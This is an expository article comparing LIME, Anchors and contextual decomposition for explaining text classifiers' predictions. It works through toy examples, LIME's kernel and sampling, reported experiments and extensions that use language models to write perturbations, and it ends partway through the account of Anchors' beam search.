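# Explaining a text model's prediction by a few of its words: LIME, Anchors and contextual decomposition compared

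## What a rationale for one prediction is

A local explanation method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. For a text model, the explanation is usually a few words from the input that led to the prediction. Researchers call these words a rationale. If a model labels a film review "positive", for example, the rationale might be "a wonderful cast". Rationales matter most when somebody has to act on a prediction, as in fact-checking or medicine, and needs more than the label to decide whether to rely on it.

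*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), whose rationale is a set of weighted words. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaced the weights with a set of words that nearly guarantees the prediction. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) proposed contextual decomposition, which splits a network's output into a part due to a chosen phrase and a part due to everything else.

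Other forms of explanation have appeared since. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Copenhagen, discusses highlighted words alongside free-text explanations and chain-of-thought reasoning, which is the steps a language model writes out before its answer. Research has moved toward these freer forms, but highlighted words still have one practical advantage, because an experimenter can delete them from the input and see whether the prediction changes. This test can't be done on a free-text explanation because its words were never in the input.

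### From words to a label

A text classifier takes a text and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" and "negative". The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) treats as standard a design in which a large network (the encoder) converts the tokens into vectors, and a small final layer (the head) converts the vectors into one raw score, or logit, per label. The classifier predicts the label with the highest score.

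The softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

With a score of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", the probability of "positive" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or about 0.88. If the score for "positive" is 4 instead, the probability is about 0.98.

The methods use different outputs from this chain. LIME uses the probability of a label (or a plain yes or no), contextual decomposition uses the raw scores, and Anchors uses only the label. Suppose that deleting a word lowers the score for "positive" from 4 to 2. The raw score halves, the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88, and the label stays the same. The word's importance therefore depends partly on which output is measured.

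Explaining one prediction means showing how the parts of an input relate to the model's output, which is a smaller task than explaining the whole model. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, separate local explanations, which concern a single input, from global ones, which concern the whole model, with explanations of a single output class in between. Ribeiro and colleagues settled for local explanations because a completely accurate account of a complex model would be the model itself. A word that matters across many texts also may not matter in a particular one, and vice versa.

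The 2018 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues warns that an explanation of one prediction may not apply to another. Its example is an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. LIME gave the word "not" a positive weight in one sentence. A reader who assumed that "not" generally has a positive influence on this model's predictions would be wrong about a second sentence, where it had none.

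### A classifier small enough to write out

Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, compared LIME and Anchors on classifiers simple enough for anyone to understand. One of them returns "positive" if the text contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". When its input is "Good, not bad", deleting words can leave eight subsets, including the full text and the empty one.

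| Words kept | Output |
|---|---|
| good, not, bad | positive |
| good, not | positive |
| good, bad | positive |
| not, bad | positive |
| good | positive |
| not | negative |
| bad | negative |
| none | negative |

The full text satisfies the rule in two ways, through "good" and through "not" with "bad", so deleting any one word leaves the output "positive". A method that scored each word by the effect of deleting only that word would give all three a zero. The toy text also contains an interaction, an effect of several words together that is not the sum of their separate effects. "Not" or "bad" alone leaves the output negative, but together they make it positive.

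The rule is crude and returns "positive" for "not good" because the phrase contains "good". A rationale for this classifier has to reflect that crudeness, since one that hid it would describe a sensible human reader instead of the classifier.

Eight outputs are easy to list, but the number doubles with each added word. A 20-word sentence has 1,048,576 subsets of words, and running a large model that many times to explain one sentence is impractical. LIME and Anchors therefore use only a sample of perturbations, which are copies of the text with some words missing or different.

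### Finished models, and models built to explain themselves

LIME, Anchors and contextual decomposition are all post-hoc methods, meaning they explain a trained model without changing it. One benefit, as Chan and colleagues point out, is that post-hoc rationales cannot reduce the model's accuracy.

The alternative is to build the rationale into the model. In a design that Lei and colleagues proposed in 2016, one module selects words and another classifies the text from those words alone. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) presents such designs as an answer to the difficulty of explaining classifiers that weren't designed to be explained, because the classifying module receives only the selected words, so those words must be responsible for its output. Training the two modules together is difficult because the all-or-nothing choice of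 whether to select a word gives the training procedure no useful gradient.

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) got around this in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* with a pipeline called FRESH. They train an ordinary classifier, score the words of each text by any method (LIME would do), and keep only the high-scoring words. Then they train a new classifier that receives only those words.

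The rationale is guaranteed to be faithful to the new classifier, but not to the ordinary classifier that supplied the scores. Jain and colleagues state that those scores need not be faithful. Someone who wants to explain a decision that an existing model has already made still needs a post-hoc method.

Researchers disagree about whether post-hoc methods can meet that need. Madsen and colleagues report the objection that it may be unreasonable to expect a good explanation from a model not designed to give one. They call the concern valid, but reply that self-explaining models tend to be specific to one task, so industry rarely builds them. According to Chan and colleagues, these models are also typically less accurate than ordinary language models, partly because the predictor cannot use the full text. The distinction between post-hoc and self-explaining methods has also become less sharp.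 In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) searched for the input mask that best preserved an ordinary trained classifier's prediction, and reported state-of-the-art paragraph-level rationales without training a specialised model.

Post-hoc methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. LIME and Anchors treat the model as a black box. They only submit altered texts and record the outputs, so the same procedure works on a random forest, a neural network or a system that the user can reach only through someone else's interface. Madsen and colleagues order methods by how much information they use and place these two near the black-box end. Contextual decomposition needs the network's weights and intermediate states, and its original equations are specific to one architecture, the LSTM. However, it works on the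 original text, so it doesn't have to run the model on a garbled one such as "good bad".

The toy classifier is a rule with no network inside, so contextual decomposition can't be applied to it until someone builds a network that computes the rule. Two such networks could give the same output for every possible text but compute it by different internal steps. LIME and Anchors would then give the same explanations for both networks, apart from sampling noise, while contextual decomposition could give different scores for each.

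### Weights, word sets and phrase scores

On a screen, all three results look much the same, each a text with some of its words in colour. Lopardo and Garreau found that LIME and Anchors can pick out different words even on very simple classifiers, although they remark that it is tempting to assume the two should roughly match.

The three methods return different objects. LIME returns a short list of words with a number for each, positive if the word counts toward the label and negative if it counts against. Anchors returns a set of words with no ranking or signs, because the claim concerns the whole set. As long as all the words stay in the text, the prediction holds in at least 95% of perturbations (the threshold in the 2018 paper). Contextual decomposition returns a number for a phrase that the user supplies. A text of *n* words contains *n*(*n* + 1)/2 unbroken phrases, which is 6 for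 the toy text and 12,880 for a review of 160 words, the average length in one of the datasets that Murdoch and colleagues used. A phrase's score can differ from the sum of its words' scores, so it can reflect interactions between the words.

Some newer methods score pairs of words, because a score for a single word cannot express a match between two words. In Sun's example, a fact-checking model compares a claim with a passage of evidence, and its prediction may depend on "Rodney" in the claim matching "Rodney" in the passage.

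A rationale is a set of words, so an anchor already is one. LIME's weights and contextual decomposition's phrase scores become one only after someone chooses a cutoff. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of texts in which people have marked the supporting evidence, uses different metrics for models that select words and models that give every word a score.

The toy text shows how much a rationale can depend on the rule for selecting words. A simple weight for each word is the share of "positive" outputs among the four subsets that contain it, minus the share among the four that do not. "Good" gets 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, while "not" and "bad" each get 3/4 − 2/4 = 0.25. (LIME's weights come from a related but more elaborate calculation.) Keeping the top word gives "good", but keeping the top two requires breaking a tie. *Learning to Explain* (2026) favours the earlier word,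 so the rationale becomes "good, not", which reads as the reverse of the prediction. Jain and colleagues also tried taking the unbroken span with the highest total, which for two words is again "good, not", without any tie. Keeping every word with a weight above 0.2 returns the whole text.

Papers differ in how many tokens they keep as the rationale. Chan and colleagues keep a fixed percentage and describe this as the most common practice. Jain and colleagues kept 30% for film reviews averaging about 730 words, which comes to more than 200 words and is not brief. *Learning to Explain* keeps as many tokens as human annotators marked on average in the training data, which is 3 for a set of film-review sentences, 9 for hate speech and 15 for sentences that test grammatical acceptability. In that last set, the rationale for any sentence with fewer than 15 tokens is the whole sentence.

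*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) lets the number of words vary from text to text, adding words until they cover a set share of the total attribution. In the toy text, "good" holds 60% of the total, so a target of 50% selects only "good" and a target of 90% selects every word.

Token scores may also have to be combined before the cut. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) examines whether word scores can reveal that a review classifier relies on actors' names. A name often spans several tokens, so the experimenters had to choose between the sum of the token scores and their maximum. They also took absolute values, which removed the information about which label the name favoured.

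None of these choices comes from the model. In Anchors, the user also chooses how reliable the set of words must be, through the 95% threshold, and this determines the set's length.

### Two questions to put to a rationale

A rationale can be judged on whether it accounts for the prediction and on whether it reads well. The first property is usually called faithfulness, the accuracy with which an explanation reflects what the model did. The second includes coherence, meaning that the words make continuous sense together, and plausibility, meaning that people find them convincing. Doing well on one doesn't show that a rationale does well on the other. DeYoung and colleagues note that agreement with human-marked words is evidence of plausibility but doesn't show whether the model relied on those words.

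For the first question they propose two checks. The prediction should hold when the model sees only the rationale, and it should weaken when only the rationale is removed.

On the second question, Brinner and Zarrieß argue for including context. "Good" means something different after "not", and a reader needs the neighbouring words to check whether a "not" is there.

In the toy text the two checks conflict. "Good" passes the keeping check but fails the removal check, because "not bad" remains and the output stays positive. "Not bad" fails the removal check for the same reason, since "good" remains. The only pairs of words that pass both checks are "good, not", which reads as the opposite of the prediction, and "good, bad", which reads as a contradiction. A three-word text with two independent reasons is an extreme case, and only tests on real classifiers can show how often the two checks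 conflict.

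## Word weights from a local linear model: LIME

The weights 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 for the toy text "Good, not bad" came from comparing the outputs with and without each word. LIME estimates such weights by regression. It deletes words at random, runs the classifier on each shortened copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the remaining words. This linear model is a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the classifier near a single input, and its coefficients are the explanation.

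### The objective and its parts

Ribeiro and colleagues stated the method in 2016 as an optimisation problem. For a classifier *f* and a text *x*, LIME returns

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

*G* is a family of models that a person can read, such as linear models or short decision trees, and *g* is one member. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*, and $\pi_x$ defines what counts as near. The penalty Ω(*g*) grows with the complexity of *g*, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model, so the best surrogate has to be simple as well as accurate.

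The formula allows many versions. Ribeiro and colleagues used linear surrogates throughout, and for text they gave each part a specific form.

The surrogate's input is a row of zeros and ones, with one entry for each distinct word in the text (1 for present, 0 for absent). The classifier itself may turn each word into a vector of several hundred numbers, which would mean nothing to a reader. For the toy text, "good, not, bad" becomes (1, 1, 1) and "good, bad" becomes (1, 0, 1). The surrogate adds up the weights of the words that are present:

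$$g(z') = w_0 + w_1 z'_1 + \dots + w_d z'_d$$

Here *z'* is the row of zeros and ones, *d* is the number of distinct words, and $w_0$ is an intercept, the surrogate's prediction for an empty text.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) describe how the released software samples shortened copies of a text in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. The software draws a number *s* uniformly at random between 1 and *d*, the number of distinct words in the text, then picks *s* of those words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. It repeats this 5,000 times by default and records the classifier's probability for the label each time. Drawing the number first makes lightly and heavily shortened copies equally common. A separate coin flip for each word would instead remove about half the words from almost every copy of a long text.

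The copies do not count equally in the fit. The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance between the copy and the original. For text the distance is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the weight then depends only on the share of words deleted:

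$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\bigl(1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The kernel width, or bandwidth, ν controls how quickly the weight falls. At the default of 0.25, a copy that has lost a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths gets 0.02. The documentation of the LIME package lists the default as 25 because the code multiplies distances by 100. The explanation is only loosely local, since a review with half its words missing still has about half the influence of an almost intact one.

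The last part, Ω, limits the explanation's length. For text, Ω is infinite if the surrogate has more than *K* non-zero weights and zero otherwise, so the task becomes finding the best surrogate with at most *K* words. An exact search is impractical, because a text of 100 distinct words has about 17 trillion sets of ten. Ribeiro and colleagues approximate it with a procedure called K-LASSO. The Lasso is a regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which forces many of them to exactly zero. As the penalty loosens, words enter the model one after another, and K-LASSO takes *K* of them. It then refits their weights by least squares, without the penalty.

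The software doesn't quite follow the paper. Its documentation lists the Lasso path as only one option for choosing words. By default, the package adds words one at a time if the user asks for six or fewer, and otherwise fits all the words and keeps those with the largest weights. The default explanation length is ten words. The final fit uses ridge regression, which shrinks the weights slightly, although Mardaoui and Garreau calculate that this hardly matters with 5,000 copies and a few dozen distinct words.

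### The fit for the toy text

With "positive" coded as 1 and "negative" as 0, a least-squares fit to the toy classifier's outputs on all eight subsets of "Good, not bad" gives "good" a weight of 0.75, "not" and "bad" weights of 0.25 each, and an intercept of 0. This fit weights the subsets equally and sets no limit on the explanation's length.

| Words kept | Classifier | Surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
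| good, not, bad | 1 | 1.25 | +0.25 |
| good, not | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| good, bad | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| not, bad | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| good | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| not | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| bad | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| none | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

The surrogate predicts 1.25 for the full text, although the true output is 1 and a probability cannot exceed 1. Its largest error is on the interaction between "not" and "bad", because a linear model has to give each word a separate weight. Least squares gives each word a weight of 0.25, which is too much for either word alone and too little for both together.

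The explanation depends on the limit *K*. With *K* = 1, the weight of "good" stays at 0.75 and the intercept rises to 0.25, so the surrogate's prediction for the full text is exactly 1. But the surrogate fits the eight subsets less well overall, and the explanation no longer includes the second way to reach "positive".

Real LIME would weight the subsets unequally. Under its sampling, one copy in three is the empty text, and each of the other six shortened texts makes up one copy in nine. Random deletion never produces the full text because it always removes at least one word. The kernel then reduces the empty text's weight to almost zero and gives the most weight to the two-word copies, all of which are positive. For this text at the default kernel width, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas for a very large number of copies give weights of about 0.82 for "good" and 0.59 each for "not" and "bad",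 with an intercept of −0.33. The prediction for the full text is then 1.67, worse than before. With an extremely wide kernel, which weights all copies equally, "good" gets 0.83 and the other two words get 0.33 each.

"Good" ranks first under every setting. The gap between the weights of "good" and "not" is less reliable and depends largely on the kernel width, which the user probably did not choose.

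### What LIME returns for models with a known answer

Mardaoui and Garreau analyzed LIME's general behavior on classifiers simple enough for the right answer to be known. They proved that as the number of copies grows, LIME's weights settle at fixed values that depend only on the model, the text and the settings. Their guarantee doesn't help much in choosing the number of copies, because the number it requires grows with the ninth power of *d* and with $e^{10/\nu^2}$, a factor of about 10<sup>69</sup> at the default width. In their simulations, 5,000 copies gave weights close to the predicted values.

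The first simple case is a linear model on TF-IDF features. TF-IDF scores a word highly if it is frequent in the text and rare in the collection the text comes from. For such a model, LIME's weight for word *j* is approximately

$$w_j \approx 1.36 \times \lambda_j \times \phi_j$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the model's coefficient and $\phi_j$ the word's TF-IDF score. A word with a coefficient of 2 and a score of 0.3 gets about 0.82. The factor 1.36 appears because the software rescales the TF-IDF scores of each text to a fixed total length, so deleting some words raises the scores of the rest. Words that the model ignores get weights near zero. Mardaoui and Garreau derived the formula for an infinitely wide kernel, but it also matched 100 runs at the default width on a text with 29 distinct words.

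The second case is a small decision tree that checks whether particular words are present. If the tree checks a single word, LIME correctly gives that word a weight of 1 and every other word 0. The larger example has the same form as the toy rule, returning 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". On a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, LIME gave all three words clearly higher weights than the rest, with the highest going to "food", which the tree checks first.

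For a review of that length, the formulas give about 0.56 for the word corresponding to "good" and 0.20 for each of the other two, compared with 0.82 and 0.59 in the three-word toy text. The rule is the same, and only the number of irrelevant words differs. LIME weights therefore shouldn't be compared between a short text and a long one.

LIME's weights are linear in the model, so the weights for the sum of two models are the sum of their separate weights, apart from sampling noise. Likewise, the LIME explanation of a random forest is the average of its trees' explanations. This holds for the full set of weights, but not after selecting *K* words, a step Mardaoui and Garreau left out of their analysis. For example, a word that ranks eleventh in both models can be among the top ten in their sum.

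The kernel width is the weakest point in the theory. In *Explaining the Explainer*, an earlier paper on LIME for tabular data, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) applied LIME to a model that adds ten times one feature, subtracts ten times another and ignores eight others. At a kernel width of 1, LIME gave the first two features weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, although their slopes are equal in size. At a width of 0.53, the second weight vanished, as if that feature had no effect. They also showed that the surrogate's prediction generally differs from the model's at the point being explained, even when the model is linear. Tabular LIME cuts each number into ranges before fitting, which text LIME doesn't need to do, so the exact figures don't carry over to text.

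The sensitivity does carry over. Mardaoui and Garreau found that the weight of the word "came" in one text was negative at kernel widths near 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width and call the default unsatisfactory in many respects. The documentation of ELI5, a software package with its own version of LIME, likewise states that a different neighbourhood size can produce the opposite explanation. So for a word near the borderline, even the sign of the weight needs checking at several widths.

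### The original tests with simulated users

The 2016 paper came before any of this theory and relied on experiments. Ribeiro and colleagues used two sets of 2,000 product reviews, one of books and one of DVDs, with 1,600 reviews in each for training and 400 for testing. LIME used 15,000 copies per explanation, three times the number that became the default, and explanations of ten words. It had three competitors:

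- Parzen, which approximates the whole classifier with a smooth function and takes the ten words with the steepest gradients.
- Greedy removal, which deletes the most influential word again and again until the label changes or ten words are gone.
- A random choice of ten words.

In the first test, the researchers trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review. Because the words each model used were known, they could measure the share that each explanation recovered. LIME averaged over 90% for both classifiers on both datasets. Greedy removal did much worse on decision trees, where deleting a single word often changes nothing, as in the toy text, where three single deletions give zeros.

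This is good evidence that LIME finds the right words when a model uses few of them. It doesn't show whether the weights are the right size, or how many irrelevant words the explanations include. Each explanation was also as long as the longest possible right answer, so it always had room for every right word.

The second test measured whether an explanation helps somebody decide whether to trust a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues declared a random 25% of the features untrustworthy, as if they were leaked data or page headers. They labeled a prediction untrustworthy if deleting all those features changed it. A simulated user then judged each prediction from the explanation alone. With LIME or Parzen, the user removed the untrustworthy words from the linear approximation and distrusted the prediction if the approximation's output changed. With greedy removal or random words, the user distrusted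 the prediction if any untrustworthy word appeared in the explanation.

The classifiers were logistic regression, nearest neighbours, a support vector machine (SVM) and a random forest of 1,000 trees. The scores below are F1 on the trustworthy predictions, averaged over 100 runs. F1 combines precision and recall, and 100 is perfect.

| Dataset and classifier | Random | Greedy | Parzen | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
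| Books, logistic regression | 14.6 | 53.7 | 84.0 | 96.6 |
| Books, nearest neighbours | 14.8 | 47.4 | 87.6 | 94.5 |
| Books, random forest | 14.7 | 45.0 | 94.3 | 96.2 |
| Books, SVM | 14.7 | 53.3 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| DVDs, logistic regression | 14.2 | 52.4 | 87.0 | 96.6 |
| DVDs, nearest neighbours | 14.3 | 58.1 | 81.7 | 91.8 |
| DVDs, random forest | 14.5 | 46.6 | 94.2 | 96.1 |
| DVDs, SVM | 14.4 | 55.1 | 87.3 | 95.6 |

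LIME does best in every row, but its lead over greedy removal overstates how much better its words are. For random and greedy explanations, the simulated user rejects a prediction if any listed word is untrustworthy. If a quarter of all features are untrustworthy, a list of ten random words contains at least one of them about 94% of the time, so the user rejects nearly everything. The rule also lowers greedy removal's score. Ribeiro and colleagues defend it because these two methods supply no weights for the user to discount, which is a fair argument for having weights.

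Parzen is the closer comparison, since its user follows the same rule as LIME's. LIME leads it by about 2 to 13 points. The test also favours LIME because it defines the truth by deleting words, the same operation LIME learns from.

In a third test, the simulated user chose between two random forests. The researchers added ten artificial words that were correlated with one label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They kept pairs of forests whose validation accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 points. The user marked the artificial words in the explanations as untrustworthy and chose the forest with fewer suspect predictions. Over 800 runs, the user chose the better forest more often with LIME's explanations than with those from greedy removal, regardless of how the researchers selected the reviews to show. Parzen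 did little better than chance, despite its good scores in the second test.

Four of the five types of classifier used word counts, and the random forest averaged one vector per word, so shuffling a review would not have changed any of the classifiers' predictions. The tests therefore fit LIME's assumptions unusually well.

### Is a list of present words enough?

LIME can explain a text model's prediction only by the presence or absence of words in the text. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that explanations of this kind cannot capture some model behaviour. They gave the example of an image classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". LIME explains image predictions by greying out patches, which cannot show that the classifier relies on the brown tint of the whole picture.

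LIME's linear model has no term for word order. "The cast saves the plot" and "the plot saves the cast" contain the same words, so LIME represents both with the same row of ones, even if the classifier uses word order to tell them apart. LIME also can't assign a weight to a word that is missing from the text. If a classifier marks an email as rude because it lacks "please", the explanation has to attribute that prediction to the words the email does contain.

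By default, LIME gives all occurrences of a word one weight, so a "good" in the opening sentence and another inside "not good" are a single feature. The LIME package has a second mode that partly solves this problem by treating each position separately and putting a placeholder where a word was removed. Its documentation recommends this mode only for classifiers that use word order. That was a sensible exception in 2016, but it now covers most of the models that people want to explain, because transformers, the architecture behind current language models, use word order.

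### Is the model close to linear near the text?

The second assumption is that a weighted sum can imitate the classifier near the text. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the classifier is highly non-linear even there, no faithful linear explanation may exist. They proposed measuring the fit on the perturbed copies and showing the result to the user. The package returns an R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces (1 is a perfect fit), and the surrogate's prediction for the original text.

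In the equally weighted toy fit, R² is 0.73, which many people would accept. The surrogate's prediction of 1.25 for a text whose true output is 1 is a clearer warning, as is its error on "not, bad". Because R² averages over all the copies, it can look acceptable even when the surrogate misses the one interaction that matters to the reader.

How far current language models depart from a weighted sum has to be measured. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) fits a richer surrogate, with a term for every combination of words. An AND term counts when all its words are present, and an OR term counts when at least one is. The toy rule needs only three AND terms, weighted +1 for "good", +1 for "not" with "bad", and −1 for all three words together. These terms reproduce all eight rows of the table exactly, while the linear fit gets only three right.

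For a text of *n* words, the richer surrogate has 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> terms to match 2<sup>*n*</sup> outputs, so a perfect match is guaranteed and is not evidence about the language model. The informative finding is that a small number of the strongest terms also approximated the outputs on all masked versions of an input. This is encouraging for short explanations in general, but less so for LIME, because a short list of terms can include pairs and triples of words, which a linear surrogate cannot represent.

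### LIME on newer language models

In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (2024), Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues applied LIME to four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a transformer that classifies text. Larger models were more accurate, but LIME's explanations did not agree any better with the words that people had marked. Heyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations match the models' internal processes less well as models grow. However, a larger model may reach the right label through words that people wouldn't choose, and LIME could be identifying those words correctly.

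The regression behind LIME also works outside text classification. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) applies it to prompts, altering their parts to find out how each affects a language model's performance.

LIME can be impractical for large language models because each perturbed copy of the text requires a separate run of the model. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest with 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop, but a large language model needs far more computation per run. *PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) trains a small network once to predict importance scores from the language model's internal representation of a text. The network can then explain new sentences without any perturbations. On sentiment, fake news, COVID-19 misinformation and depression, the paper reports more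 than 92% agreement with LIME and with SHAP, a related method that divides a prediction among the words by a rule from game theory. This agreement supports using the network as a faster substitute for LIME, but it isn't evidence that either is faithful, and the network presumably inherits LIME's errors.

Other researchers have kept LIME's regression but changed how the altered copies are made. Deleting words produces text such as "movie bad", which did not appear in the classifier's training data. *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the variations instead, and also returns the edits that would most affect the classifier's decision. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, object that a free paraphrase changes vocabulary, syntax and tone together, so the regression can't separate their effects on the output.

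LIME-LLM keeps LIME's row of zeros and ones. For each row, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiment) leaves the words marked 1 unchanged and replaces those marked 0 with new words. Half of the replacements should preserve the classifier's label, and the other half should change it. "The movie was bad" might become "The movie was great" instead of LIME's "The movie was". LIME-LLM needs only 20 such copies per text, and it measures their nearness to the original by averaging word overlap and similarity of meaning.

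Mihaila and colleagues compared the methods on 150 texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly, 50 from each of three datasets. They scored each method by ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a word marked by human annotators above an unmarked one. Random ranking would score 0.5.

| Method | Film-review sentiment | Hate speech | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
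| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM comes first in every column, though 0.598 is not far above guessing. LLiMe also failed to return a valid explanation for 86% of the hate-speech texts, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's low scores to broken text, which is plausible for ungrammatical sentences because deleting words from them only yields more bad sentences. But a method given pure noise should score about 0.5, and LIME's 0.255 means it tended to rank the marked words last. Computing the weights for the wrong label would have that effect, and the LIME package explains label 1 by default. Mihaila and colleagues also give LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, but the documentation gives 25 for text, equivalent to 0.25. Either the paper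 misstates the setting or the baseline ran with an unusual kernel, so the reported improvement of 34% to 135% over LIME is hard to trust.

The new method deliberately masks the words most likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words, and the language model then determines which replacements would flip the label. The explanation can therefore partly reflect the language model's associations between words and labels. These associations are likely to resemble the human annotators' judgments, so the explanation can score well on the test even if the BERT classifier relied on different words. The small number of copies makes the problem worse. A sentence with 20 or more distinct words has more weights to fit than copies to fit them to, so the weights depend partly on the complexity penalty.

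Mihaila and colleagues replaced one component at a time, with mixed results. When GPT-4.1 wrote the copies, the sentiment score fell from 0.681 to 0.578. They conclude that the combined measure of nearness works best, but in their results word overlap alone did better on ungrammatical sentences (0.622) and similarity of meaning alone did better on sentiment (0.697).

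## Word sets sufficient for a prediction: Anchors

LIME's weights describe a classifier near one text, but they don't show which other texts they apply to. Ribeiro and colleagues called this problem unclear coverage, and in 2018 they proposed Anchors to solve it. Anchors returns a rule of the form "if these words are in the text, the model will almost always give the same label." If any of the words is missing, the rule doesn't apply.

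Ribeiro and colleagues measured how well people understood a model by "human precision". A person predicts the model's output on new inputs, and human precision is the share of correct predictions among those the person feels sure of. Someone who is often sure and often wrong has misunderstood the model, so Ribeiro and colleagues preferred explanations that let people predict fewer cases with fewer mistakes.

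### Precision and coverage

An LSTM in the 2018 paper labels the sentence "This movie is not bad" positive, and the anchor for this prediction is the pair "not" and "bad". To test the pair, the software keeps both words, changes the others at random and runs the classifier on each altered sentence. The precision of a word set *A* is the share of these perturbations that keep the original label:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z|A)}\left[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\right]$$

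Here *x* is the original text, *f* is the classifier, and *z* is drawn from *D*(*z*|*A*), the distribution of perturbed texts that contain every word in *A*. The bracket equals 1 if the label is unchanged and 0 otherwise. The set *A* is an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold τ, which is 0.95 in all the paper's examples.

In the paper, Anchors replaces words with random ones of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar meanings. The public software instead replaces words with an unknown-word placeholder by default.

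Precision alone is easy to achieve. If the anchor contains the whole text, nothing is left to change and the precision is 1, but the rule then applies to hardly any other text. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore also measure coverage, the probability that a perturbation contains the anchor when the software hasn't fixed any words in advance. Among all the anchors, they look for the one with the highest coverage:

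$$\max_{A \,:\, P(\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge\tau)\,\ge\,1-\delta} \mathrm{cov}(A)$$

The probability *P* is needed because the software can only estimate precision from a sample of perturbations. With δ = 0.05, the probability that the precision is at least 95% should itself be at least 95%. If all *n* perturbations sampled so far have kept their label, the lower bound on the precision is δ<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which takes 59 perturbations to reach 0.95.

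### Growing a rule word by word

A long text has too many subsets of words to test them all, so the search builds the rule one word at a time. It starts with an empty rule, which applies to every text, and creates a candidate from each word. It then keeps the candidate with the highest precision and forms new candidates by adding each remaining word to it separately. It repeats this step until a candidate qualifies as an anchor.

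Each perturbation requires a run of the classifier, so the search tries not to waste them on poor candidates. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who wants to find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine. A pull creates one perturbation with the rule's words in place, and it pays 1 if the label stays the same. An existing algorithm called KL-LUCB decides which machine to pull:

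1. It computes an estimate and a confidence interval for the precision of each candidate.
2. It picks the candidate with the highest estimate, and its strongest rival, which is the other candidate with the highest upper bound.
3. It draws one perturbation for each of the two and updates their intervals.
4. It stops when the rival's upper bound is no more than a tolerance ε above the leader's lower bound.

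The search draws few perturbations for a clearly poor candidate and many to separate two close ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the precision of the candidate it selects is within ε of the best. The search then checks that candidate against the threshold of 0.95. If the confidence interval for its precision includes 0.95, the search draws more perturbations until the whole interval lies on one side.

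"KL" stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which the algorithm uses to calculate the intervals. An early version of the method, presented in the workshop paper *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), used Hoeffding's inequality instead, which gives a much looser bound for precisions near 1. In the example above, it would require 600 perturbations without an exception instead of 59.

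The greedy search can't undo a bad choice, and it returns the first anchor it finds, whatever its coverage. The final version is a beam search, which keeps the *B* best candidates at each length instead of one. When a candidate qualifies as an anchor, the search keeps it if its coverage is higher than that of the best anchor so far. The search also discards any candidate with lower coverage than the best anchor, because adding words can only reduce coverage. It always ends, since the full text is a valid anchor.

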